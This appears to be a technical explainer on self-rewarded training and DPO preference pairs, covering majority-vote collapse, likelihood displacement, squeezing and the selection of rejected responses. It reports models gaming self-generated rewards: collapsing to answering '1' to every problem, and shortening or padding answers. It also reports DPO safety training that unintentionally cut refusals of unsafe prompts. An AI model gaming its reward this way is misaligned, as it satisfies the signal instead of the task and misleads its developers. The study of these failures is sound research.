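A gold signal is easy to obtain for mathematics problems with known answers, so most of the evidence on longer runs comes from them. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with majority-vote rewards. Each step used 16 problems and 32 answers to each. They tested the model on separate competition problems and trained a second model with rewards based on the true answers.

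On DAPO, a set of about 17,400 difficult problems, the two models improved at about the same rate at first. The self-labelled model's accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about twice the starting model's accuracy and 75% of the final accuracy of the model trained on true answers. Its accuracy then collapsed as its reward and its KL divergence from the starting model both rose sharply. By step 1,200 it was writing incoherent strings of words and giving the final answer "1" to every problem.

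The collapse is more severe than in the example of the sum, where the model only became more likely to repeat a mistake it already made. Majority voting rewards matching answers, so a model that always answers "1" gets the highest reward on any question. On a difficult dataset, this may be easier to learn than the mathematics. On an easier dataset of 12,000 problems, the model collapsed only after more than two passes through the data. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

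To find out whether poor settings were to blame, He and colleagues tried five self-generated rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and tuned each one separately. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. The most stable combination they found for majority voting lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. The rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | How the answers changed |
|---|---|
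| Majority vote | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Self-certainty (how far each next-token distribution is from uniform) | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Probability of the whole answer | Answers became too short, since every extra token lowers the product |
| Average confidence per token (two versions) | Answers filled up with repeated text, which is easy to predict |

They also trained the same model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it had preferred at the start, right or wrong. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one.

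The outcome depends heavily on the starting model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 training problems. Training on self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Majority voting helped only the Qwen models that had extra pretraining in mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B, a general model, improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output.

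### Why wrong votes often do little harm at first

Majority voting can strengthen wrong answers, yet it works nearly as well as true labels for hundreds of steps. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes this to the way training adds up the updates from many prompts and applies the total to shared parameters. At ordinary batch sizes, a prompt's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the answer to that prompt. The example of the sum leaves out the effect of other prompts because it has only one.

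On their account, the effect of wrong labels depends on whether they push the parameters in the same direction. If 100 wrong labels push in unrelated directions, their combined push is only about 10 times as strong as a single one, compared with 100 times if they all push the same way. Correct labels share a direction, so in a large batch they outweigh errors that push in unrelated directions.

The measurements fit this account. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 prompts, yet the batch's combined update raised the expected accuracy on 82% of those prompts. Wilson and colleagues also compared the directions of updates from different labels by the cosine of the angle between them (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Across five models, the expected update from majority-vote labels had a cosine of about 1 with the update from true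 answers.

A further test separated the effect of the number of label errors from the effect of their pattern. Reversing 20% of the true labels at random left the cosine at about 1. Reversing 20% using a rule based on response length cut it to 0.29, and reversing 31% this way made it slightly negative.

A model can therefore improve on some problems even when its majority votes on others are wrong. The base model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems, and after 20 steps of majority-vote training it was right on 13 of those 66. That is about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce, and the run had not trained on the test problems. Similarly, when He and colleagues trained on six problems whose top-rewarded answers were mostly wrong, two other problems went from wrong to right. However, training directly on those two had already corrected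 them, so they may have been easy to correct.

True labels still gave better results over the whole run. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with true labels. The gap between the vote reward and accuracy widened from 0.09 to 0.15 with majority-vote rewards, and stayed at 0.09 to 0.10 with true labels.

The run was also short, covering 5,120 prompts (20 steps of 256), whereas the model of Shafayat and colleagues peaked after 6,400 to 9,600. The two sets of results are compatible if errors start out scattered and become alike later. A policy that drifts towards answering "1" everywhere makes the same error on every prompt, and such errors can't cancel out. Neither team tracked the direction of the errors through a collapse, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

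Errors may do more harm when a model judges its own prose than when it votes on answers to arithmetic problems. A judge that favours long answers makes the same kind of error on every prompt from the first step, which would fit the growth in length that Yuan and colleagues saw. Wilson and colleagues did not test written self-grades, but they measured a cosine of 0.98 for a separately trained reward model, a small but measurable deviation that they attribute to preferences of this sort.

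### Remedies that slow the damage

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with true answers, and found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their test sets, so a small labelled sample was enough to choose a good checkpoint. But early stopping doesn't correct any of the model's labels, and it gives up the further learning that true answers would have allowed.

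They also took all the labels from the starting model's votes and kept them fixed. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy. The starting model's mistakes remain in the labels, but the policy can no longer raise its reward by changing what counts as correct. However, Wilson and colleagues found that although labels from the frozen starting model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, the update they produced contained far less of the update that true answers would produce.

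Training on only the easiest third of DAPO prevented collapse for three passes through the data and gave accuracy close to that from training on the full set with true answers. Choosing the problems by how often the model's own answers agreed also worked, and needs no labels. The majority answer is presumably wrong less often on easy problems. The reward also levelled off early at around 0.9, leaving little to gain from further agreement. Shafayat and colleagues expect that a long enough run could still collapse.

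Other methods check for more kinds of agreement. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also has the model answer a rephrased version of each question and uses the votes on both versions. On three Qwen models trained on mathematics problems, the accuracy of its votes stayed stable, while the accuracy of plain majority voting fell sharply. Rephrasing can expose a mistake that depends on the wording, but not a repeated error such as carrying 1 instead of 2, which gives 101 however the question is phrased.

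*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) adds a consistency check to the self-rewarding loop. It ranks each set of answers twice, once with the current model and once with the model from the previous round, and measures how well the rankings agree. When agreement is low, the DPO loss treats the labels as uncertain, so the model learns less from them. This should reduce the harm from unstable grades. But two successive versions of a model are likely to share most of their misconceptions, and their rankings will agree on the errors that result.

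Meta-Rewarding, by Wu, Yuan and colleagues, trains the judge along with the policy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the original loop trains the model to answer but not to grade, and that a judge that stops improving limits the quality of the labels and encourages reward hacking. In Meta-Rewarding, the model writes answers, grades them, and then grades its own grading, with DPO applied to both the answers and the grades. The method also includes a measure to counter the preference for long answers. Better grading can remove careless errors, but the same network still gives the final verdict, so a false belief that distorts both its answers and its grades may also distort its evaluation of those grades.

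### Remedies that bring in outside information

Removing a shared error requires information that doesn't depend on the model's own beliefs, and the model can get this information before self-training begins. Rahman and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics, then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning for 43,500 problems, keeping only examples with correct final answers. Majority-vote training then produced substantial gains, whereas the standard instruction-tuned version had stayed flat or declined. Fine-tuning on the final solutions without the reasoning did not produce this effect. This preparation leaves fewer mistakes for majority voting to reinforce, but voting can still reinforce those that remain.

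Outside information can also enter during training, either from human answers, as in SPIN, or from an answer key or a program when problems have a definite solution. He et al. give the example of integration, where finding a formula for an integral is hard but a program can check a proposed one by evaluating it at a few points. They report preliminary evidence that rewards based on such checks avoid the rise and fall. In the example of the sum, a calculator would reward 111 from the first round, even though most of the model's answers are different. Where no program can check the answer, developers need people, or at least a judge whose mistakes differ from the model's.

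## What does a hard negative do to a training update?

A hard negative can make a preference pair more informative, because the two responses differ in fewer irrelevant ways. But the label can also be less reliable, and lowering the negative's probability can lower the chosen response's probability too. The balance between these effects depends on what makes the negative hard.

### Five measures of hardness

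Take the earlier prompt for a proof that the sum of two odd integers is even. Each of these rejected responses is hard by one measure and easy by another:

| Measure of hardness | A hard rejected response | Why it can also count as easy |
|---|---|---|
| Small gold margin | A valid proof by remainders, slightly less clear than the chosen one | It shares few words with the chosen proof |
| High probability under the policy | "3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 9 = 16, so the sum is always even", from a model that often argues by example | It isn't a proof, so the gold margin is large |
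| Similarity to the chosen response | The proof that uses $k$ for both integers | It is invalid, so the gold margin is large |
| High validation loss | A clear proof that a labeller rejected by mistake | Its gold score is far from that of the "chosen" response, but higher |
| High proxy score despite low quality | Three pages of fluent algebra built on a false lemma | The policy rarely writes anything like it |

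Developers measure validation loss by training a model on some of the pairs and computing its preference loss on the rest. A predicted margin of 3 gives a loss of 0.05, and a margin of −3 gives a loss of 3.05. A high loss may mean that the distinction is subtle or that the label is wrong, and developers can't tell which from the loss alone.

The last measure is most closely related to over-optimisation, because a policy optimised against a proxy tends to produce responses that the proxy scores too highly. But finding such responses for training requires a gold signal.

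### The two factors of the DPO gradient

Let $m$ be the margin in implicit reward between the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$. For one pair, DPO moves the policy's parameters in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ weights each pair. It is 0.95 at a margin of −3, 0.5 at zero and 0.05 at 3, so pairs that the policy hasn't yet separated get more weight. The bracket gives the direction of the update, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one.

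At the first step of DPO, the policy equals the reference, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5, however hard it is. The weight later falls for pairs that the policy separates quickly and stays high for the rest, including mislabelled ones. With a small $\beta$, the weight can take a long time to fall, because even a modest margin requires a very large change in the odds between the two responses. DPO therefore keeps lowering the probability of a rejected response long after it has become very small.

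### What a near miss teaches

Suppose a scorer uses three features of a proof: whether it is valid, on topic and formally laid out. The chosen proof has all three, $(1,1,1)$, and the rejected paragraph on the Pythagoreans has none, $(0,0,0)$. Training on that pair raises all three weights by the same amount. The scorer then gives the same score to a valid but informal proof, $(1,1,0)$, and an invalid but formal one, $(0,1,1)$.

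The proof that reuses $k$ lacks only validity, so the difference between it and the chosen proof is $(1,0,0)$. Training on this pair therefore changes only the weight on validity, and the scorer then gives the valid informal proof the higher score. If the labeller had accidentally swapped the two, training would still have changed only that weight, but in the direction that favours invalid proofs.

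In DPO, any opening tokens that the two responses share have the same gradient in both, so these gradients cancel exactly in the bracket. After the first difference, the model predicts each token from different preceding text, so even the gradients for identical words cancel only approximately.

### Near-ties and wrong labels

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller prefers the worse response with probability $\sigma(-\text{gold margin})$. The following table shows how quickly the labels become unreliable:

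| Gold margin | Wrong labels | Average signal | Labels needed for a clear signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 0.45 | 1 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.23 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 45% | 0.05 | 400 |

The signal is the true probability that the better response wins minus the probability that the policy implies, which is 50% at the start of training. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that one DPO step changes a response's log-probability in proportion to this signal, if the update to one response doesn't affect the others. The last column gives the number of independent labels needed for the average signal to be twice its standard error. Most datasets have only one label per pair, and each label affects the update with the full starting weight of 0.5, whether or not it is right.

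Wrong labels on near-ties do little harm directly. If the policy always gave the labelled winner, wrong labels would lower expected quality by 0.09 at a gold margin of 0.2, by 0.27 at a margin of 1 and by 0.14 at a margin of 3. The loss is largest at the middle margin because labellers still make many mistakes there, and each mistake lowers quality by more than it would on a near-tie.

Systematic bias is more worrying. Suppose labellers add 0.5 to the score of the longer response, and the longer response is worse. At a gold margin of 3, the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 8%. At a margin of 0.2, it rises from 45% to 57%, so most labels are wrong, and the wrong labels all push the model towards longer responses.

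None of this applies to the two proofs if a program checks them, because the program always labels them correctly. Labelling errors come with small gold margins, but similar responses can have large gold margins. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) likewise treats low-margin pairs and mislabelled pairs as related but distinct problems.

### Lowering one response can lower another

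Suppose a model can answer a question with "No", "Never" or "Yes", and scores each answer using two features, roughly how strongly the answer denies something and whether it refers to time. Each answer's probability is proportional to $e^{w\cdot f}$, where $f$ is the answer's feature vector and $w$ is the vector of model parameters. At the start $w = (0,0)$, so the three answers are equally likely.

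The preference pair has "No" as the chosen response (A) and "Never" as the rejected one (B). The gradient of the difference in their log-probabilities is $A - B = (-1,-1)$. A step of 0.5 in this direction moves $w$ to $(-0.5,-0.5)$, with these results:

| Answer | Features | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "No" (chosen) | $(1,0)$ | 33.3% | 24.5% |
| B: "Never" (rejected) | $(2,1)$ | 33.3% | 9.0% |
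| C: "Yes" (unseen) | $(-1,0)$ | 33.3% | 66.5% |

The update achieved the loss's objective, since "No" is now 2.7 times as likely as "Never". But "Never" is a stronger denial than "No", so moving the model away from "Never" makes all denials less likely, and "Yes" gains the most.

The chosen answer gains probability when the rejected answer is less similar to it. If we replace "Never" with "Tomorrow", which has features $(0,1)$, the same step raises "No" to 57.6% and lowers the other two answers to 21.2% each. The chosen answer is again 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one.

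More generally, let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small DPO step changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l$$

The first term is the effect of raising the chosen response, and the second is the side effect of lowering the rejected one. The chosen response loses probability when the side effect is larger. With "No" and "Never", the two terms are equal at the start, and "No" falls because "Yes" gains probability during the step.

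### From single words to refusals

The toy example imitates an experiment in *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024). They used DPO to train models on one-token answers to a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and versions of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained most. These figures are averages over ten runs, taken at the largest drop during training. Earlier explanations of likelihood displacement had involved long responses or interactions between many pairs, but this experiment had neither.

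When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the lost probability moved to variants such as lowercase "yes". Razin and colleagues call this displacement of probability *benign* when the responses that gain it are as good as the chosen one, and *catastrophic* when they are much worse.

For longer responses, they derived a score that predicts displacement from the model's hidden embeddings, the vectors from which it predicts each next token. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected responses, the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) is

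$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as the expression for a small step, with the sign reversed. Replacing the embeddings with the toy features gives 1 for "Never" and −1 for "Tomorrow".

To test the score, the team trained three models on sets of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. The chosen responses' log-probability rose in sets with low scores but fell in sets with higher scores, and it fell more as the scores increased. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. So two responses can look alike without interfering much, and the two proofs may be an example.

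Pairs with high CHES scores often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one. Nearly all of the model's embeddings point in broadly similar directions, so extra tokens in the rejected response raise the score. The team therefore filtered the data with a length-adjusted version of CHES.

In a safety experiment in "Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization", displacement made models refuse fewer unsafe prompts, although the training was meant only to increase refusals. The experiment used unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, with two responses per prompt sampled from the model itself. Refusals were labelled as better than compliance. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4%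 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also prevented it, but refusal rates dropped again when more pairs were kept. Adding a loss term that raises the chosen response's probability prevented the fall too, but filtering increased refusals more.

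The low-scoring pairs tended to contain one refusal and one compliant answer, so the filter removed many pairs with two responses of the same type. Such filtering also discards any useful distinctions in those pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against removing difficult pairs and proposes changing how the model trains on them.

### Squeezing, a danger of unlikely negatives

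Lowering a response can also distort the policy when its similarity to the chosen response plays no part. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the *squeezing effect*. Suppose a model has four possible answers, each with its own adjustable score, and we take one gradient step of size 1 to lower the log-probability of a single answer:

| Answer | Start | After lowering D | After lowering A |
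|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

D had only one percentage point of probability to lose, but lowering it raised A by ten points at the expense of B and C. This is because each of the other scores rises in proportion to that answer's current probability, so the most probable answer gains the most. Lowering A instead spreads probability over all the alternatives. The squeezing effect is therefore most severe when the negatives are *easy*, meaning they have low probability under the policy. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for models that take images as well as text.

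In this four-answer model, a full DPO update would not cause squeezing, because the upward push on the chosen answer would cancel the effect that the downward push on the rejected answer has on the other two. The cancellation is incomplete for longer responses. Once the two responses diverge, the model predicts the rest of the rejected response from text that doesn't occur in the chosen response, so those predictions get only the downward push.

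Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in DPO runs on Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The chosen responses, the rejected ones and paraphrases of both all became less probable. At each position in the chosen response, they also recorded the log-probability of whichever token was most probable at that point in training. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. Concentrating probability on these tokens may make a model more likely to repeat phrases.

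One remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely. This alone made the answers slightly worse, with win rates of 47% against a model prepared the usual way. After four epochs of DPO, the win rate was 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

Squeezing doesn't readily explain the fall in refusals, because those rejected responses came from the model itself and probably weren't rare at the start. Negatives that are likely under the policy may reduce squeezing, but they can still interfere with a similar chosen response.

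The effect of a single step also doesn't reliably predict the effect of a whole run. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split DPO's gradient into an upward part, which raises the probability of the preferred answer, and a downward part, which lowers the probability of the rejected one. They measured whether each part moved the model towards the answers it would give at the end of training. For new prompts from the training distribution, most of this movement came from the upward part, and the downward part had no clear effect. For prompts from another dataset, the downward part at first moved the model away from its final answers and later towards them.

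### Do the gradients of similar pairs vanish?

If the chosen and rejected responses are identical, their gradients cancel and DPO's gradient for the pair is exactly zero. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) prints such a pair from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, in which both responses are "Female." Pairs that are merely similar may not be harmless, even though one might expect their gradients to nearly cancel.

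But the feature vectors of two responses can point in nearly the same direction and still be far apart. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have a cosine of 0.89, but the vector for "Never" is more than twice as long. The difference between them is therefore as large as the difference between "No" and "Tomorrow", so the update doesn't vanish.

When the difference really is small, each step is small too, but the pair's weight stays high because the margin grows slowly. In a linear model, widening the log-ratio by 1 takes a parameter change of length 1 if the difference has length 1, and length 10 if it has length 0.1. A short run may barely change the model on such a pair. A run long enough to separate the two responses has to move the parameters much further, which can cause more side effects on other responses.

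As the label-noise table shows, a small gold margin brings only the average gradient over many labels close to zero, and the update from any single label can still be as large as for other pairs.

### Changing the loss

Several methods keep the difficult pairs and weaken the push on the rejected response. DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

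$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - f\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

With $f = 0.5$, the same step in the toy example leaves "No" at 33.3%, lowers "Never" to 20.2% and raises "Yes" to only 46.5%, but the log-ratio between "No" and "Never" grows by 0.5, half as much as under DPO. Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds whenever the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. In a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the gradients did so for 71.4% of UltraFeedback's test pairs. The team recommends a factor close to 1, which reduces the margin only slightly.

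Bounded-DPO, which Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) propose in *Rethinking DPO*, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

At the first step, this has the same effect as DPO-Shift with $f = \lambda$. As the rejected response becomes rarer, the fixed second term makes up more of the mixture, so the downward push on that response fades. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the push starts at half of DPO's strength and falls to about 9% of it (at equal weight $\sigma(-m)$) once the rejected response has a tenth of its original probability. This should also limit squeezing. For a single pair, Cho and colleagues prove that the chosen response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its original probability if every step lowers the loss.

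A term added to raise the probability of the chosen response is hard to tune because, with common settings, it pushes that probability up at least ten times as hard as DPO itself does. Training can then turn into plain imitation of the chosen responses.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) presents SquaredPO, which changes the penalty from which the loss is derived. The implicit reward becomes $\beta(\log z)/z$, where $z$ is the response's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the reference model. When a chosen response falls to a tenth of its reference probability, its reward drops to $-23\beta$, compared with $-2.3\beta$ under DPO, so the loss resists the fall much more strongly.

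Pipano and colleagues justify this choice with a general condition. A divergence of this type is an average of a function $f(z)$, and they prove that displacement can follow if $f$ has its minimum below $z = 1$. The usual function for KL divergence, $z\log z$, has its minimum at about 0.37, so it doesn't meet the condition for avoiding displacement. But $z\log z - z + 1$ defines the same KL divergence and gives the same DPO loss, and its minimum is at 1. Meeting the condition therefore can't be enough to prevent displacement. Any protection has to come from the steeper reward, and they do report less displacement than with DPO.

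A different approach is to preserve the combined probability of the two responses. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, add a penalty when the sum of their length-adjusted probabilities differs from its value under the reference model. If we hold the combined probability of "No" and "Never" at two thirds and again make "No" 2.7 times as likely as "Never", "No" rises to 49%, "Never" falls to 18% and "Yes" stays at 33%. The penalty applies even when an unseen response deserves more probability, so it may also limit useful shifts of probability to responses outside the pair.

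### When displacement is over-optimisation

If over-optimisation means that quality stalls or falls, displacement can happen without it, because the chosen response can lose probability to others that are just as good. Im and colleagues' description of displacement as a common manifestation of over-optimisation is therefore too broad. In their own experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO made the chosen responses less likely but raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 18.8% to 21.7%.

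They found that much of the drop in a response's log-probability came from a few tokens. Most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in a response typically lost about 10, which makes it about 22,000 times less likely. One such token makes the exact response very improbable, even if the model could still write nearly the same answer with a different word there.

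The same DPO run also lowered the average score on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks by 3.3 points. With the added penalty and probabilities adjusted for length, that average rose by 3.0 points and the AlpacaEval win rate reached 25.0%. This suggests part of the displacement was harmful. Displacement is probably more dangerous in mathematics than in open-ended chat, because few answers to a mathematics problem are correct, so the displaced probability would likely go to wrong ones.

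A high probability for the chosen response doesn't guarantee quality either. When Im and colleagues trained the same model using DPO with an added term that raises the chosen response's probability, its AlpacaEval win rate fell to 4.1%, far below its starting value. Reinforcement learning against a reward model can also over-optimise, even though it has no chosen responses whose probability could fall.

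The fall in refusals counts as both displacement and over-optimisation, since the loss improved while the model got worse at what it was being trained to do. But its cause differs from that of the padded summaries, where the reward model overrated padding and a more accurate one would have helped. In the "No" and "Never" example, the label is already correct, so more accurate labelling of the same pair would change nothing. Developers would have to change the pair or the loss, or sample "Yes" from the policy and label it as worse.

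## Which rejected responses produce the best models?

When developers select rejected responses once, before training, the best ones are usually clearly worse than the chosen response but still recognisable attempts at an answer. Models tend to learn little from rejected responses that are nearly as good as the chosen one, and using the very worst responses available can also lower model quality. Results differ on how much the choice matters, largely because experiments measure difficulty differently and take their responses from different sources.

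### Picking a pair from hundreds of answers

A common way to build DPO data is to have the model write several answers to each prompt, score them with a reward model, and pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether more answers give better pairs. They trained four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model wrote up to 200 answers per prompt, and ArmoRM, an open reward model, scored them.

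More answers per prompt did not reliably help. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 45.2% with 5 answers, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400, the largest number tested. The model scored 23.8% before this training.

To find better pairs, the team computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores for each prompt. They took seven answers: the lowest, the highest, and those closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. They trained each of the four models separately on each of the 21 possible pairings. With chosen answers at $\mu+2\sigma$, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a win rate of 48.18% when the rejected answers were at $\mu-2\sigma$ and 34.63% when they were at $\mu+\sigma$.

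A further set of runs drew 400 answers per prompt. With the highest-scoring answer always the chosen one, the win rates were:

| Position of the rejected answer | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.1% |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.3% |
| $\mu$ | 48.2% |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.3% |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.4% |

Xiao and colleagues recommend $\mu-2\sigma$ for the rejected response, but using an average answer worked almost as well. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points, which makes the three middle rows too close to rank. The results support avoiding both ends of the range more strongly than they support any exact position between them.

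The same breadth explains why the team's practical recipe works. It takes the highest-scoring of all the answers as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring of five random answers as the rejected one. Xiao and colleagues treat the lowest of five as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$, but if scores follow a normal distribution, it lies only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean on average. With this recipe, all four models improved as the number of answers rose from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. The gain over earlier work is small, though. With 400 answers per prompt, pairing the top answer with a rejected one at $\mu-2\sigma$ gave 49.1%, compared with 48.2% reported in the SimPO paper for ordinary DPO with five answers.

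It is less clear why the lowest-scoring answer makes a poor negative. Xiao and colleagues argue that the gap between the highest and lowest scores grows with the number of answers, until the loss is nearly flat and gives little signal. But their derivation puts ArmoRM's scores into the loss, whereas DPO's loss uses implicit rewards. These start out equal however far apart ArmoRM's scores are, so the loss can flatten only after the policy has learned to separate the two answers.

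Another possibility is that the worst of 400 answers contains some rare failure, such as garbled text. The policy could then lower its loss by avoiding a mistake it hardly ever made. The paper doesn't describe these answers, so this is a guess.

### What best-and-worst pairs leave out

A short calculation suggests a further reason for the decline. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. A pair of responses $y$ and $y'$ then appears with $y$ as the winner in proportion to $\pi_w(y)\,\pi_l(y')$, and with $y'$ as the winner in proportion to $\pi_w(y')\,\pi_l(y)$. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that $y$ wins. In the Bradley-Terry model the logarithm of these odds is the difference in reward, so, up to a constant for each prompt,

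$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}, \qquad \pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) uses the first formula to study reward models. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives the second.

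For best-and-worst pairs, let $u$ again be the fraction of the policy's responses that score below $y$. The best of $N$ responses has density $Nu^{N-1}$ and the worst has density $N(1-u)^{N-1}$, so the learned reward is

$$r = (N-1)\log\frac{u}{1-u}$$

This reward ranks responses in the same order as the labeller does, but its scale grows with $N$. The ideal DPO policy depends on $(N-1)/\beta$, so going from 5 samples to 400 at the same $\beta$ has the same effect on it as keeping 5 samples and dividing $\beta$ by about 100. In practice the best and worst responses are not independent, because they come from the same $N$ samples, but Pukdee and colleagues prove that this dependence matters less as $N$ grows, provided the rewards are bounded.

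Rafailov and colleagues found that a small $\beta$ lets the model drift further and makes quality decline earlier. Xiao and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 0.01 for every sample size with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the constraint may have become too weak for the data and caused part of the decline. Real training stops far short of the ideal policy, so this is only a hypothesis. Raising $\beta$ along with the number of samples would test it.

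Pukdee and colleagues identify a separate drawback of a large $N$. Wider margins make each comparison more informative, but the comparisons cover fewer kinds of pairs. If a sports league only ever matched its champions against the bottom team, we would learn little about the teams in between.

Comparisons between two above-average responses become more important as a policy improves. Pairing the best of $N$ samples with the worst gives such a comparison only if all $N$ are above average. This happens 25% of the time with two samples, 3% with five, and about once in a million with 20. Pairing the best of 20 with a random one of the other 19 gives one 47% of the time.

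They conclude that a large $N$ is most useful when labels are scarce, and a smaller one when labels are plentiful. They also show that the learned margin between two responses grows with the share of sampled responses that score between them, so developers can widen the margins they care about by changing which responses they sample. They analyse the reward model, not a policy trained with it. Missing comparisons also can't fully explain the results of Xiao and colleagues. A rejected answer at $\mu-2\sigma$ worked as well as an average one, even though it never provides a comparison between two good answers either.

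### How much the rejected response matters

Changing the chosen response often has a larger effect than changing the rejected one. Pan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on UltraFeedback prompts, each with five responses that a Skywork reward model sorted into tiers from best to worst. They ran each configuration three times.

When the chosen response was always the best one, moving the rejected response from the worst tier to the second-best lowered the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 36.5% to 33.6%. When the rejected response was always the worst one, moving the chosen response from the second-lowest tier to the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. The rejected response also made less difference than the chosen one on a smaller set of Open Assistant prompts.

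When the gap between the chosen and rejected responses is wide, the chosen response is usually of higher quality too, which can make the gap look more useful than it is. Pan and colleagues isolated the gap's effect by changing only the rejected responses. Widening the average gap in reward-model score from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the win rate by 1.4 percentage points. In a second pair of datasets, widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the win rate by 0.8 points.

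Most of the improvement in their experiments didn't require rejected responses. Ordinary supervised training on the best responses raised the win rate from 12.7% to 35.8%, close to the 36.5% from DPO on the best and worst responses. Many of the best responses came from other models, so imitation alone could teach the policy to write better answers than before.

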